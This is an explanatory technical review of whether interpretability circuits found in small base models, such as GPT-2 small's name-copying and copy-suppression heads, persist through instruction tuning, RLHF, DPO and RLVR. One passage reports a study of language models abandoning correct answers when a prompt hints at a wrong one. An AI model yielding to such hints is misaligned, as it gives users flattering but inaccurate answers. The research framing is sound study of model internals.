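# Whether circuits found in small base language models survive instruction tuning and RLHF

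## The question, and what post-training changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Companies build chat assistants in two phases. They first train a model to predict ordinary text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further until it follows instructions and gives answers people like. This second phase is called post-training. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a model carry out a given task. Much of the field's most detailed work has been on small base models, but almost everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one.

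GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. Two of the 26 make the name that the model is about to repeat less likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the much larger GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The training kept the architecture, so every head in the base model has a counterpart in the same position in the assistant. If GPT-2 small were turned into an assistant this way, it would most likely still answer "Mary". It is much less obvious that the same 26 heads would produce the answer, or that the two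 suppressing heads would still suppress the name.

No published study appears to have repeated the full analysis of the suppressing heads on an instruction-tuned or RLHF-trained version of a small base model. Much of the answer therefore has to be inferred from related tasks and larger models.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GPT-2 small passes these lists through 12 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running state at each token position as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer,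 an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the odds between them. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

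Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Because the outputs simply add up, a researcher can ask what one particular head contributed. A head does two separable things. Its QK part (for query and key) scores how strongly the current position should attend to each position up to that point, and its OV part (for output and value) determines what the head brings over from there. In symbols, the output of a head at position *i* is

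$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, the attention weights $A_{ij}$ come from the QK part, and the product $W_OW_V$ is the OV part. A head that copies names needs both: a QK part that finds the name and an OV part that raises the logit of whatever the head has found. Further training could alter one and leave the other alone. A head might go on attending to "Mary" and stop promoting it, or go on promoting whatever it attends to and start attending to "John".

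The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had had little success in understanding them, and Wang and colleagues also concentrated on heads. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still complete the sentences with any single MLP except the first switched off, but failed when all the MLPs after the first were switched off together. Their map of 26 heads therefore covers only some of the machinery that the task needs, and post-training could change the rest.

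In this literature, a circuit is the part of a network responsible for one behaviour. The network is treated as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs and embeddings, and whose edges are the routes by which one node feeds another. To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing unrelated names. The remaining network could still do most of the task. This tests the circuit only on one task and one set of sentences, and the same heads may function quite differently on other text, including chats.

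### The stages of post-training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the effect of post-training on a single prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name and then continues with what look like scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from that base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

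Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses token by token, the same objective as in pretraining. When the examples are instructions, this is usually called instruction tuning. SFT also teaches the model the chat format, the layout of user and assistant turns in which it will later receive prompts. The amount of data varies widely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts, while Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used about 939,000.

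Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next in the classic recipe. Ouyang and colleagues asked hired labelers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. They used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. They then generated responses with the SFT model, scored them with the reward model, and used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole recipe changed the model's behaviour enough that labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

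Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that RLHF maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response, *r* the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model this stage started from, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, training could push the model into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores no longer mean much. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports β = 0.05 as its standard setting, and 0.0325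 with larger reward models.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the problem above, in which the best model is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Turned around, this expresses the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard statistical model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ this leaves the loss

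$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Training on it raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and the reference model again serves as the anchor.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newest of the common stages, replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a reply has the number of paragraphs the user asked for. Lambert and colleagues placed it last, after SFT and DPO. Many RLVR projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of answers to one question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard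 deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the question provides no reward signal.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of these stages while training far fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix (768 is the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream), a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 589,824. Such small updates can still change behaviour a great deal. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how models give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They applied LoRA to the base model Llama 3.1 8B using only about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which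 contained such hints. In chat format, the resulting model gave in at least as often as the Tülu 3 SFT model.

### What the KL penalty leaves free

The KL term depends only on output probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that RLHF leaves the model's internals mostly alone. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities incur the same penalty, whatever their heads are doing. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying the name when the usual heads are knocked out. If training moved the copying from the usual heads to the backups and "Mary" kept its probability, the penalty would barely change.

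The KL penalty also constrains the model less than it appears to. It normally measures divergence from the SFT model, so it does not undo or limit the changes SFT made to the base model. Training applies the penalty to responses to post-training prompts, which are unlikely to include sentences about Mary and John. Some projects omit it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a KL penalty.

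A small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their internal representations are similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines the last representation before the logits. If two models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, then under a mild condition these representations match up to an invertible linear transformation. But for any KL divergence above zero, however small, the paper constructs two models at least that close in their outputs whose representations no linear transformation relates. The construction shuffles the directions that represent different tokens while making the models increasingly confident, so that their disagreements fall on tokens with almost no probability, which add little to the KL divergence.

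A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), rules out such extremes by assuming that every token has at least some minimum probability τ. KL then bounds the squared distance between the two models' logits, but with a multiplier of 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million and the bound gives very little practical assurance.

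These theorems show what can happen between any two models in a broad family. A post-trained model, however, starts from its own base model's weights and moves away from them in small steps, which is a good reason to expect much of the base model's machinery to stay where it was. The penalty doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### Five ways in which a circuit can hold

Suppose again that an assistant made from GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" to "John". A test of outputs can establish only that the behaviour has survived. A stronger claim is that the components have survived, meaning that the heads that mattered in the base model still matter and no others have become important. Even then, the connections may have changed. For instance, the heads that copy the name may now take their input from different earlier heads. The algorithm GPT-2 small uses is, in effect,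 to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. After training, different heads could carry out those steps, and the old heads could carry out new ones. Finally, even if the heads, connections and algorithm are all unchanged, the heads may have a stronger or weaker effect on the answer than before.

Existing results show that a circuit can survive in one of these senses but not another. Gupta and colleagues found that the heads responsible for the giving-in already exist in base models. The effect of a hint still grew between the DPO checkpoint and the final one in 12 of 13 comparisons, so the components behind that behaviour persisted while its strength changed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared where Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version process simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The maps of influential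 layers and token positions were almost identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. Internal states transplanted from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always still worked, but transplants in the other direction often failed. This suggests that post-training had added something at the old locations that the base model could not use, a change that the maps did not show.

### What "base" and "RL" mean in the literature

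Strictly, a base model has been trained only on next-token prediction over ordinary text, but many papers use "base" for whatever model their own training started from. Rafailov and colleagues call the SFT model the "base reference policy". *DeepSeekMath* applies GRPO to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, and Lambert and colleagues note that a Nemotron model they compare with was trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rather than from the underlying base model. A before-and-after comparison on such a model covers only the last part of post-training. If instruction tuning had already rearranged a circuit, the circuit could still look stable in that comparison.

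The term "RL" needs similar care, because much recent work under that name rewards checked answers and involves no human raters. The final RL stage that Gupta and colleagues examined is RLVR in both of the training pipelines they followed. The Tülu 3 recipe doesn't include classic RLHF earlier either, since its preference stage is DPO and draws largely on synthetic preference data. The difference could matter especially for copying and repetition. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, and a reward for style may well affect whether a model repeats itself, whereas a reward for a correct sum has no obvious connection to repetition. Evidence that RLVR leaves a copying head unchanged is therefore only weak evidence that RLHF would too.

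## How small base models copy names and suppress repeats

Researchers call the task in the Mary and John sentence indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order, and drew the names from a list of 100 single-token first names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The score evidently depends on the prompts and on what counts as a success, so a gap of that size between a base model and an assistant is meaningful only if both are tested on the same prompts and scored the same way.

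### One sentence through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence with one head's output taken from the copy, letting the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits, and blocking other heads from passing it on. If the logit difference fell, the direct route from that head to that destination carried information needed for the task. After finding the heads that feed the logits, they looked for the heads that feed those, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven kinds. In the usual notation, L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

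| Kind of head | Heads | Acts at | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | attends to the first "John" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | attends to "went", the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
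| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | mostly minor until the name movers are gone |

In the same sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the previous-token heads copy information about "John" into the residual stream at "went", marking it as the preceding word.

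At the second "John", the model detects the repetition in two ways. The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went", because the record stored there matches the current token. Induction heads normally continue patterns by raising the logit of B after a sequence of the form A B … A. Here B is "went", but the model instead uses the output of both kinds of head to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in outputs from sentences in which the first "John" was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

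The S-inhibition heads act at the final "to". (S stands for the subject, John.) They put about half of their attention on the second "John" and carry what they find there into the query side of the name movers' QK parts. What they carry consists of a position signal, which marks the place of the first "John", and a token signal, which identifies the name itself. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for example, inverts the position signal and leaves the token signal alone. The results fit a simple sum:

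$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

Each *s* is +1 when the signal is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the token signal concerns an unrelated name. With a correct token signal and an inverted position signal, the logit difference was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The circuit therefore relies more on where the repeated name appears than on which name it is. The position signal seems to encode relative position, since putting a longer passage in front of the sentence only changed the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.57. This is mildly encouraging for chat prompts, which also put extra text in front, though the text a chat format adds is unusual.

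The name movers now attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and raise its logit. Their OV matrices copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues multiplied a name's representation by a name mover's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers would therefore copy "John" equally well if they attended to it, and earlier heads determine that they copy "Mary".

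L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to "Mary", but their OV parts have the opposite sign. In the isolated circuit, removing both raises the logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues guessed that these two heads make the model's predictions less confident, because the training loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

If this map is right that the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors, and it does. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. The map is still incomplete. The circuit alone achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently.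 The worst set produced a discrepancy of 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Other parts of GPT-2 small can evidently do much of this task under some conditions, and a change in training could bring them into use.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined L10H7 across OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, and found that the head has a more general function than the IOI task reveals. On that task alone it looks like a defect, because it lowers the right answer. In the phrase "All's fair in love and war", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love" after "and" (prior copying). L10H7 attends back to the first "love" (attention) and lowers the logit of "love" at the output (suppression), which leaves more probability for "war". Similarly, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess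 Adobe passwords", the head suppresses a third "Adobe".

The IOI result follows from the same three steps. By layer 10, the name movers in layer 9 have already made "Mary" a strong prediction, and "Mary" occurs earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 attends to it and makes it less likely, even though it is the correct answer here. The effect is too weak to change the model's top prediction.

To measure how often L10H7 performs copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the model's ten strongest predictions at that layer, was one of the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

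The paper then derives the behaviour from the head's weights. This requires a representation of each vocabulary token on its own, without context. McDougall and colleagues use the output of the first MLP for this purpose, because GPT-2 small seems to rely on it more than on the raw embedding. Deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream right after the first MLP even lowered the model's average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. With $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, $W_U$ for the unembedding and $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ for the first MLP, the effect of the head's OV part is the matrix

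$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The matrix for attention head L10H7 has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column lists how much the head adds to every token's logit when it attends to that column's token. A copying head would have large positive entries on the diagonal. In L10H7, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of", "the" and "their". The pattern was only a little weaker on real text. When L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

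The corresponding matrix for the QK part is

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row shows how strongly L10H7 attends to every possible earlier token when the residual stream at the current position predicts the row's token. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so the head attends most to the token the model is predicting. This could also happen if the head just matched similar vectors wherever they occur, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. McDougall and colleagues checked this by using ordinary token representations on both sides instead of predictions on one side, and the diagonal stood out much less.

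### How much of the head this explains

These matrices describe an idealised head that processes one token at a time. To measure how much of the real head's behaviour they account for, McDougall and colleagues devised the copy-suppression-preserving ablation, which deletes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. The ablation keeps L10H7's contributions from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replaces the others with averages. It then reduces each remaining contribution to the part that lowers the logit of its source token. In the "love and war" example, L10H7 can still lower the logit of "love" because of the earlier "love", but can do almost nothing else.

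The score compares this ablation with one that replaces the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the average KL divergence between the normal model's output and its output under the copy-suppression-preserving ablation, and $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is the same quantity under the full replacement. The score would be 100% if copy suppression were all the head did, but it was 76.9%. Restricting only the OV part gave 81.1%, and only the QK part 95.2%. In the 1% of predictions where L10H7 mattered most, the score was 88.1%.

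The 76.9% figure depends on the choice of metric and ablation. The same ablation preserved only 45% of the head's effect when the effect was measured by the absolute change in the model's loss at each token. A stricter ablation, in which the attention pattern depends only on the predictions in the residual stream and the identity of earlier tokens, preserved 25%. This rose to 61% after McDougall and colleagues let related words count together and fitted an adjustment for each token. The original ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although L10H7 scored highest. Copy suppression is still a good description of the head's main role, but L10H7 in a post-trained model could score 70% or 80% on the original measure without doing quite the same thing as before.

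L10H7 also suppresses words related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the real-text cases in which it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, although it improved them on average. The same is true of most heads in the last three layers.

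L10H7 seems to do something similar on text without meaning. McDougall and colleagues compared many heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where an induction head would raise the logit of the token that comes next in the repeat. Heads that lowered that logit also tended to suppress names on the IOI task, and L10H7 ranked highest on both measures. A test of whether the head survives post-training could therefore use random tokens as well as sentences about Mary and John, and a version based on the two matrices would need no prompts.

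### Self-repair and calibration

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Later heads had changed their behaviour in response, which is now called self-repair. The eight backup name movers took over much of the copying, and the negative heads lowered the logit for "Mary" by less than before. One negative head, L10H7, even began to raise it slightly.

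Copy suppression explains how the negative heads partly compensate when name movers are removed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1. Removing the name movers takes away the 3, but "Mary" is then no longer a strong prediction, so the negative heads stop subtracting and the net loss is only 2. McDougall and colleagues added up how much each later component's contribution rose when they removed name movers, and L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the total. L11H10 also compensates when L10H7 is removed, because the repeated word is still a strong prediction one layer later and L11H10 suppresses it more.

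McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are removed. This response depends mostly on information written by the name movers that McDougall and colleagues could not identify, and little on how strongly the residual stream predicts the name. Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training and so would favor models with backups. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without it.

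Because of self-repair, removing a head can make it look much less important than it is, which makes it harder to measure a circuit before and after training.

Copy suppression also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate probability on fewer tokens and make the model more overconfident. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 stands out for doing the opposite, as do L11H10 and L8H10 to a lesser extent. Reducing overconfidence is useful under the pretraining loss because raising the probability of a correct token from 99% to 99.9% reduces the loss by only about 0.009. If that token is wrong, the same increase cuts the probability left for all other tokens to a tenth, which raises the loss on the true token by about 2.3.

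Suppressing heads may form to limit overconfidence, but McDougall and colleagues present this as speculation, alongside two other explanations. Early heads may learn to repeat words too often, because a word that has occurred once is more likely to occur again, and suppressing heads may then correct this. Or suppressing heads may cancel a side effect of using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which makes a model more likely to repeat the current token. This last explanation cannot account for suppressing heads in models with separate matrices, although the strongest examples came from models that share one.

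If suppressing heads exist because the next-token loss penalizes confident errors, supervised fine-tuning keeps that pressure in place, since it uses the same loss. In RLHF, the reward model scores whole responses rather than individual tokens, so only the KL penalty would preserve the suppression, and only indirectly. Suppressing heads may therefore be less likely to survive RLHF than instruction tuning, though this is a conjecture.

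### The same jobs in other tasks and larger models

These heads can differ between base models even before post-training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path-patching analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They found all the main steps of the IOI circuit again, with one notable difference. The negative head, L19H1, attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John", which helps the model answer correctly. It was the most important single head for the logit difference.

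As in GPT-2 medium, copy-suppression heads contribute positively to the IOI task in Pythia, a family of open base models of many sizes trained on the same data (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*). By the time these heads act, the model already strongly predicts both names, and the heads lower the prediction for the one that occurs more often. Lowering a predicted word that has already appeared can therefore hurt the answer in one model and help it in another. If a suppressing head changed from hurting to helping after post-training, the head itself might have changed, or the earlier layers might be predicting different words when it acts.

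Merullo and colleagues also compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task that looks quite different. After a worked example, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads (78%). Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy, but the repeated name in IOI is the one to avoid, while the repeated object in Colored Objects is the one to look up. In Colored Objects, three other heads carry the information about the repeated object to the heads that do the copying.

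L19H1 and the S-inhibition heads go unused in Colored Objects. L19H1 put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, where attention often has little effect, and typically less than 5% on the colours. The S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt the answer. When Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Forcing only L19H1 gave 78.1%, and forcing only the S-inhibition heads gave 81.5%. L19H1 could already suppress a wrong answer, but the prompt hadn't directed its attention to one. A suppressing head that appears inactive in an assistant's chat format could likewise have an intact OV part but be attending elsewhere.

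Some tasks reuse little of the IOI circuit. For the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, only 3 of the 18 components Merullo and colleagues identified in GPT-2 medium belonged to the IOI circuit. For naming a country's capital, 4 of 16 did, and all four were heads that copy. Larger models also share fewer heads between tasks. The ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in IOI and the ten in Colored Objects had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the family. Several of the leading IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still copied words on both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so comparing circuits by which heads they use is likely to show more changes in a larger model, even if the model does the job in much the same way.

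A much smaller circuit than GPT-2 small's can also solve a task of this kind. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version with six names and fixed sentence patterns. A model with one head gave each of the two names in a sentence a probability of about one half. A model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs got every case right. One head raised the scores of both names, while the other raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's, so their effects on the wrong name roughly cancelled. The toy task is much easier than English, and an assistant made from GPT-2 small would start with the 26-head circuit.

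### How the heads change during pretraining

Pythia's developers released 154 pretraining checkpoints of each model, so researchers can follow a circuit as it develops. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that early in training the models get the IOI task wrong more often than chance. Pythia 160M did worst after 2,000 training steps, when it preferred the right name in only 31.7% of sentences. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving throughout this phase. Nine further training runs of the same size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

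Dahiya and Blondin's proposed explanation is that copying develops before suppression. At the worst point, they replaced the outputs of a fixed set of heads with averages from sentences in which no name is repeated. This improved the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. To check that these heads copy names, they changed only the name that the heads read at the first "John", and the heads' contribution shifted to the substituted name.

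In each finished model, they then looked for the head that contributes most to the right answer and traced it back to the worst point.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second "John", worst point → end of training | 0.009 → 0.934 | 0.062 → 0.336 | 0.014 → 0.527 |
| Direct push on the logit of "John", worst point → end | −0.03 → −6.22 | −0.005 → −2.10 | −0.03 → −7.27 |
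| Fall in the finished model's logit difference without the head | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Share of the gap closed by transplanting the finished head | 35% | 68% | 41% |

For the last row, Dahiya and Blondin copied only the head's finished weights into the model at its worst point in training. This switched the average preference from "John" to "Mary" at all three sizes. Changing the weights of one head out of 144 can therefore reverse the behaviour on many sentences, so even a short period of further training could plausibly strengthen or weaken suppression noticeably. However, no single head is essential, since the finished models still preferred the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases without their suppressing heads.

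In the 410M model, a head's attention and its direct effect on the output can move in opposite directions even during pretraining. From the first measured checkpoint after the worst point to the end of training, L12H12's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.72 to 0.34, while its direct effect against "John" grew from −0.25 to −2.10. Measuring only attention would suggest that suppression had faded.

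Dahiya and Blondin selected these heads for their effect on the IOI task and did not test them on ordinary text, as McDougall and colleagues did with L10H7. It is still unknown whether L8H9, L12H12 and L11H0 are copy-suppression heads in that general sense. The detailed account also applies only to the three Pythia sizes. In two GPT-2 models that another group trained independently, copying again became important before suppression did, but the main suppressing head was different in each model. Head numbers are therefore of little use for comparing separately trained models, but they are useful for comparing a base model with an assistant that inherits its weights.

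So the more relevant baseline is how much heads change within one run after the circuit has formed. Tigges and colleagues tracked the IOI circuit and three others across 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia 160M, head L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task stayed roughly constant. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help smooth such handovers, but they did not test this.

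To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, they measured three steps at many checkpoints: how much of the direct effect on the answer comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads, how much these heads depend on S-inhibition heads, and how much the S-inhibition heads depend on induction and duplicate-token heads. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. Larger models use duplicate-token heads, but Pythia 160M does not. The scores are coarse. They stay high as long as some heads of each kind perform that step, so they would not show a change in how an individual head operates.

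In the 70M and 160M Pythia models, the components in the circuit changed more from checkpoint to checkpoint than in larger models. GPT-2 small is close to the 160M model in size, so some turnover among its heads would be unsurprising under any further training. However, consecutive Pythia checkpoints in the main part of training are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. If the 939,000 prompts used to fine-tune Tülu 3 came to 1,000 tokens each with their responses, one pass through them would be less than half of that interval. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, which also differs from pretraining in its data and learning rate. But if a name mover or suppressing head changed function within so few tokens, ordinary drift would be an unlikely explanation. The clearest control would be the same base model trained for equally long on ordinary text.

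## How to test whether a circuit has survived training

To test whether a base model's circuit has survived in an assistant trained from that model, a researcher can run the circuit inside the assistant and measure how much of the task it still does. She can also search for the assistant's circuit from scratch and compare the two. If something has changed, she can look for what changed by moving parts from one model to the other or by inspecting an attention head's weights.

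### Running the old circuit in the assistant

Faithfulness measures how much of a model's performance a circuit keeps with everything outside it switched off. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference on the task and F(C) the circuit's. Wang and colleagues report the absolute gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which was 0.46 for their 26 heads. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, use the ratio F(C)/F(M), with accuracy in place of the logit difference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, first subtract the score F(∅) of the model with every component switched off:

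$$f=\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

The subtraction matters most for accuracy, because guessing between two names is right half the time. If a circuit scores 60% and the full model scores 90%, the plain ratio is 0.67, but *f* is 0.25.

The gap and the ratio can disagree when training makes the model better at the task. Suppose the base model's logit difference is 3.5 and its circuit's is 3.0, and both double in the assistant. The ratio stays at 0.86, but the gap doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. If instead the assistant's logit difference is 7.0 and the old circuit's is 4.5, the ratio falls to 0.64, even though the old circuit contributes more than before. A comparison should therefore report F(C) and F(M) separately for each model.

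A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out copy suppression entirely. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit with no negative or backup name movers. The gap between its logit difference and the model's was just 0.1, smaller than the gap for the full 26-head circuit. The omissions probably cancelled out, since removing suppressing heads raises the logit difference and removing helpful ones lowers it. Mueller and colleagues distinguish two purposes that faithfulness scores often mix, using a curve of *f* for circuits of many sizes. The area under the curve rewards finding components that help, while the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1 penalizes a circuit for doing either better or worse than the model. Anyone looking for copy-suppression heads needs the second score, though it can also miss errors that cancel.

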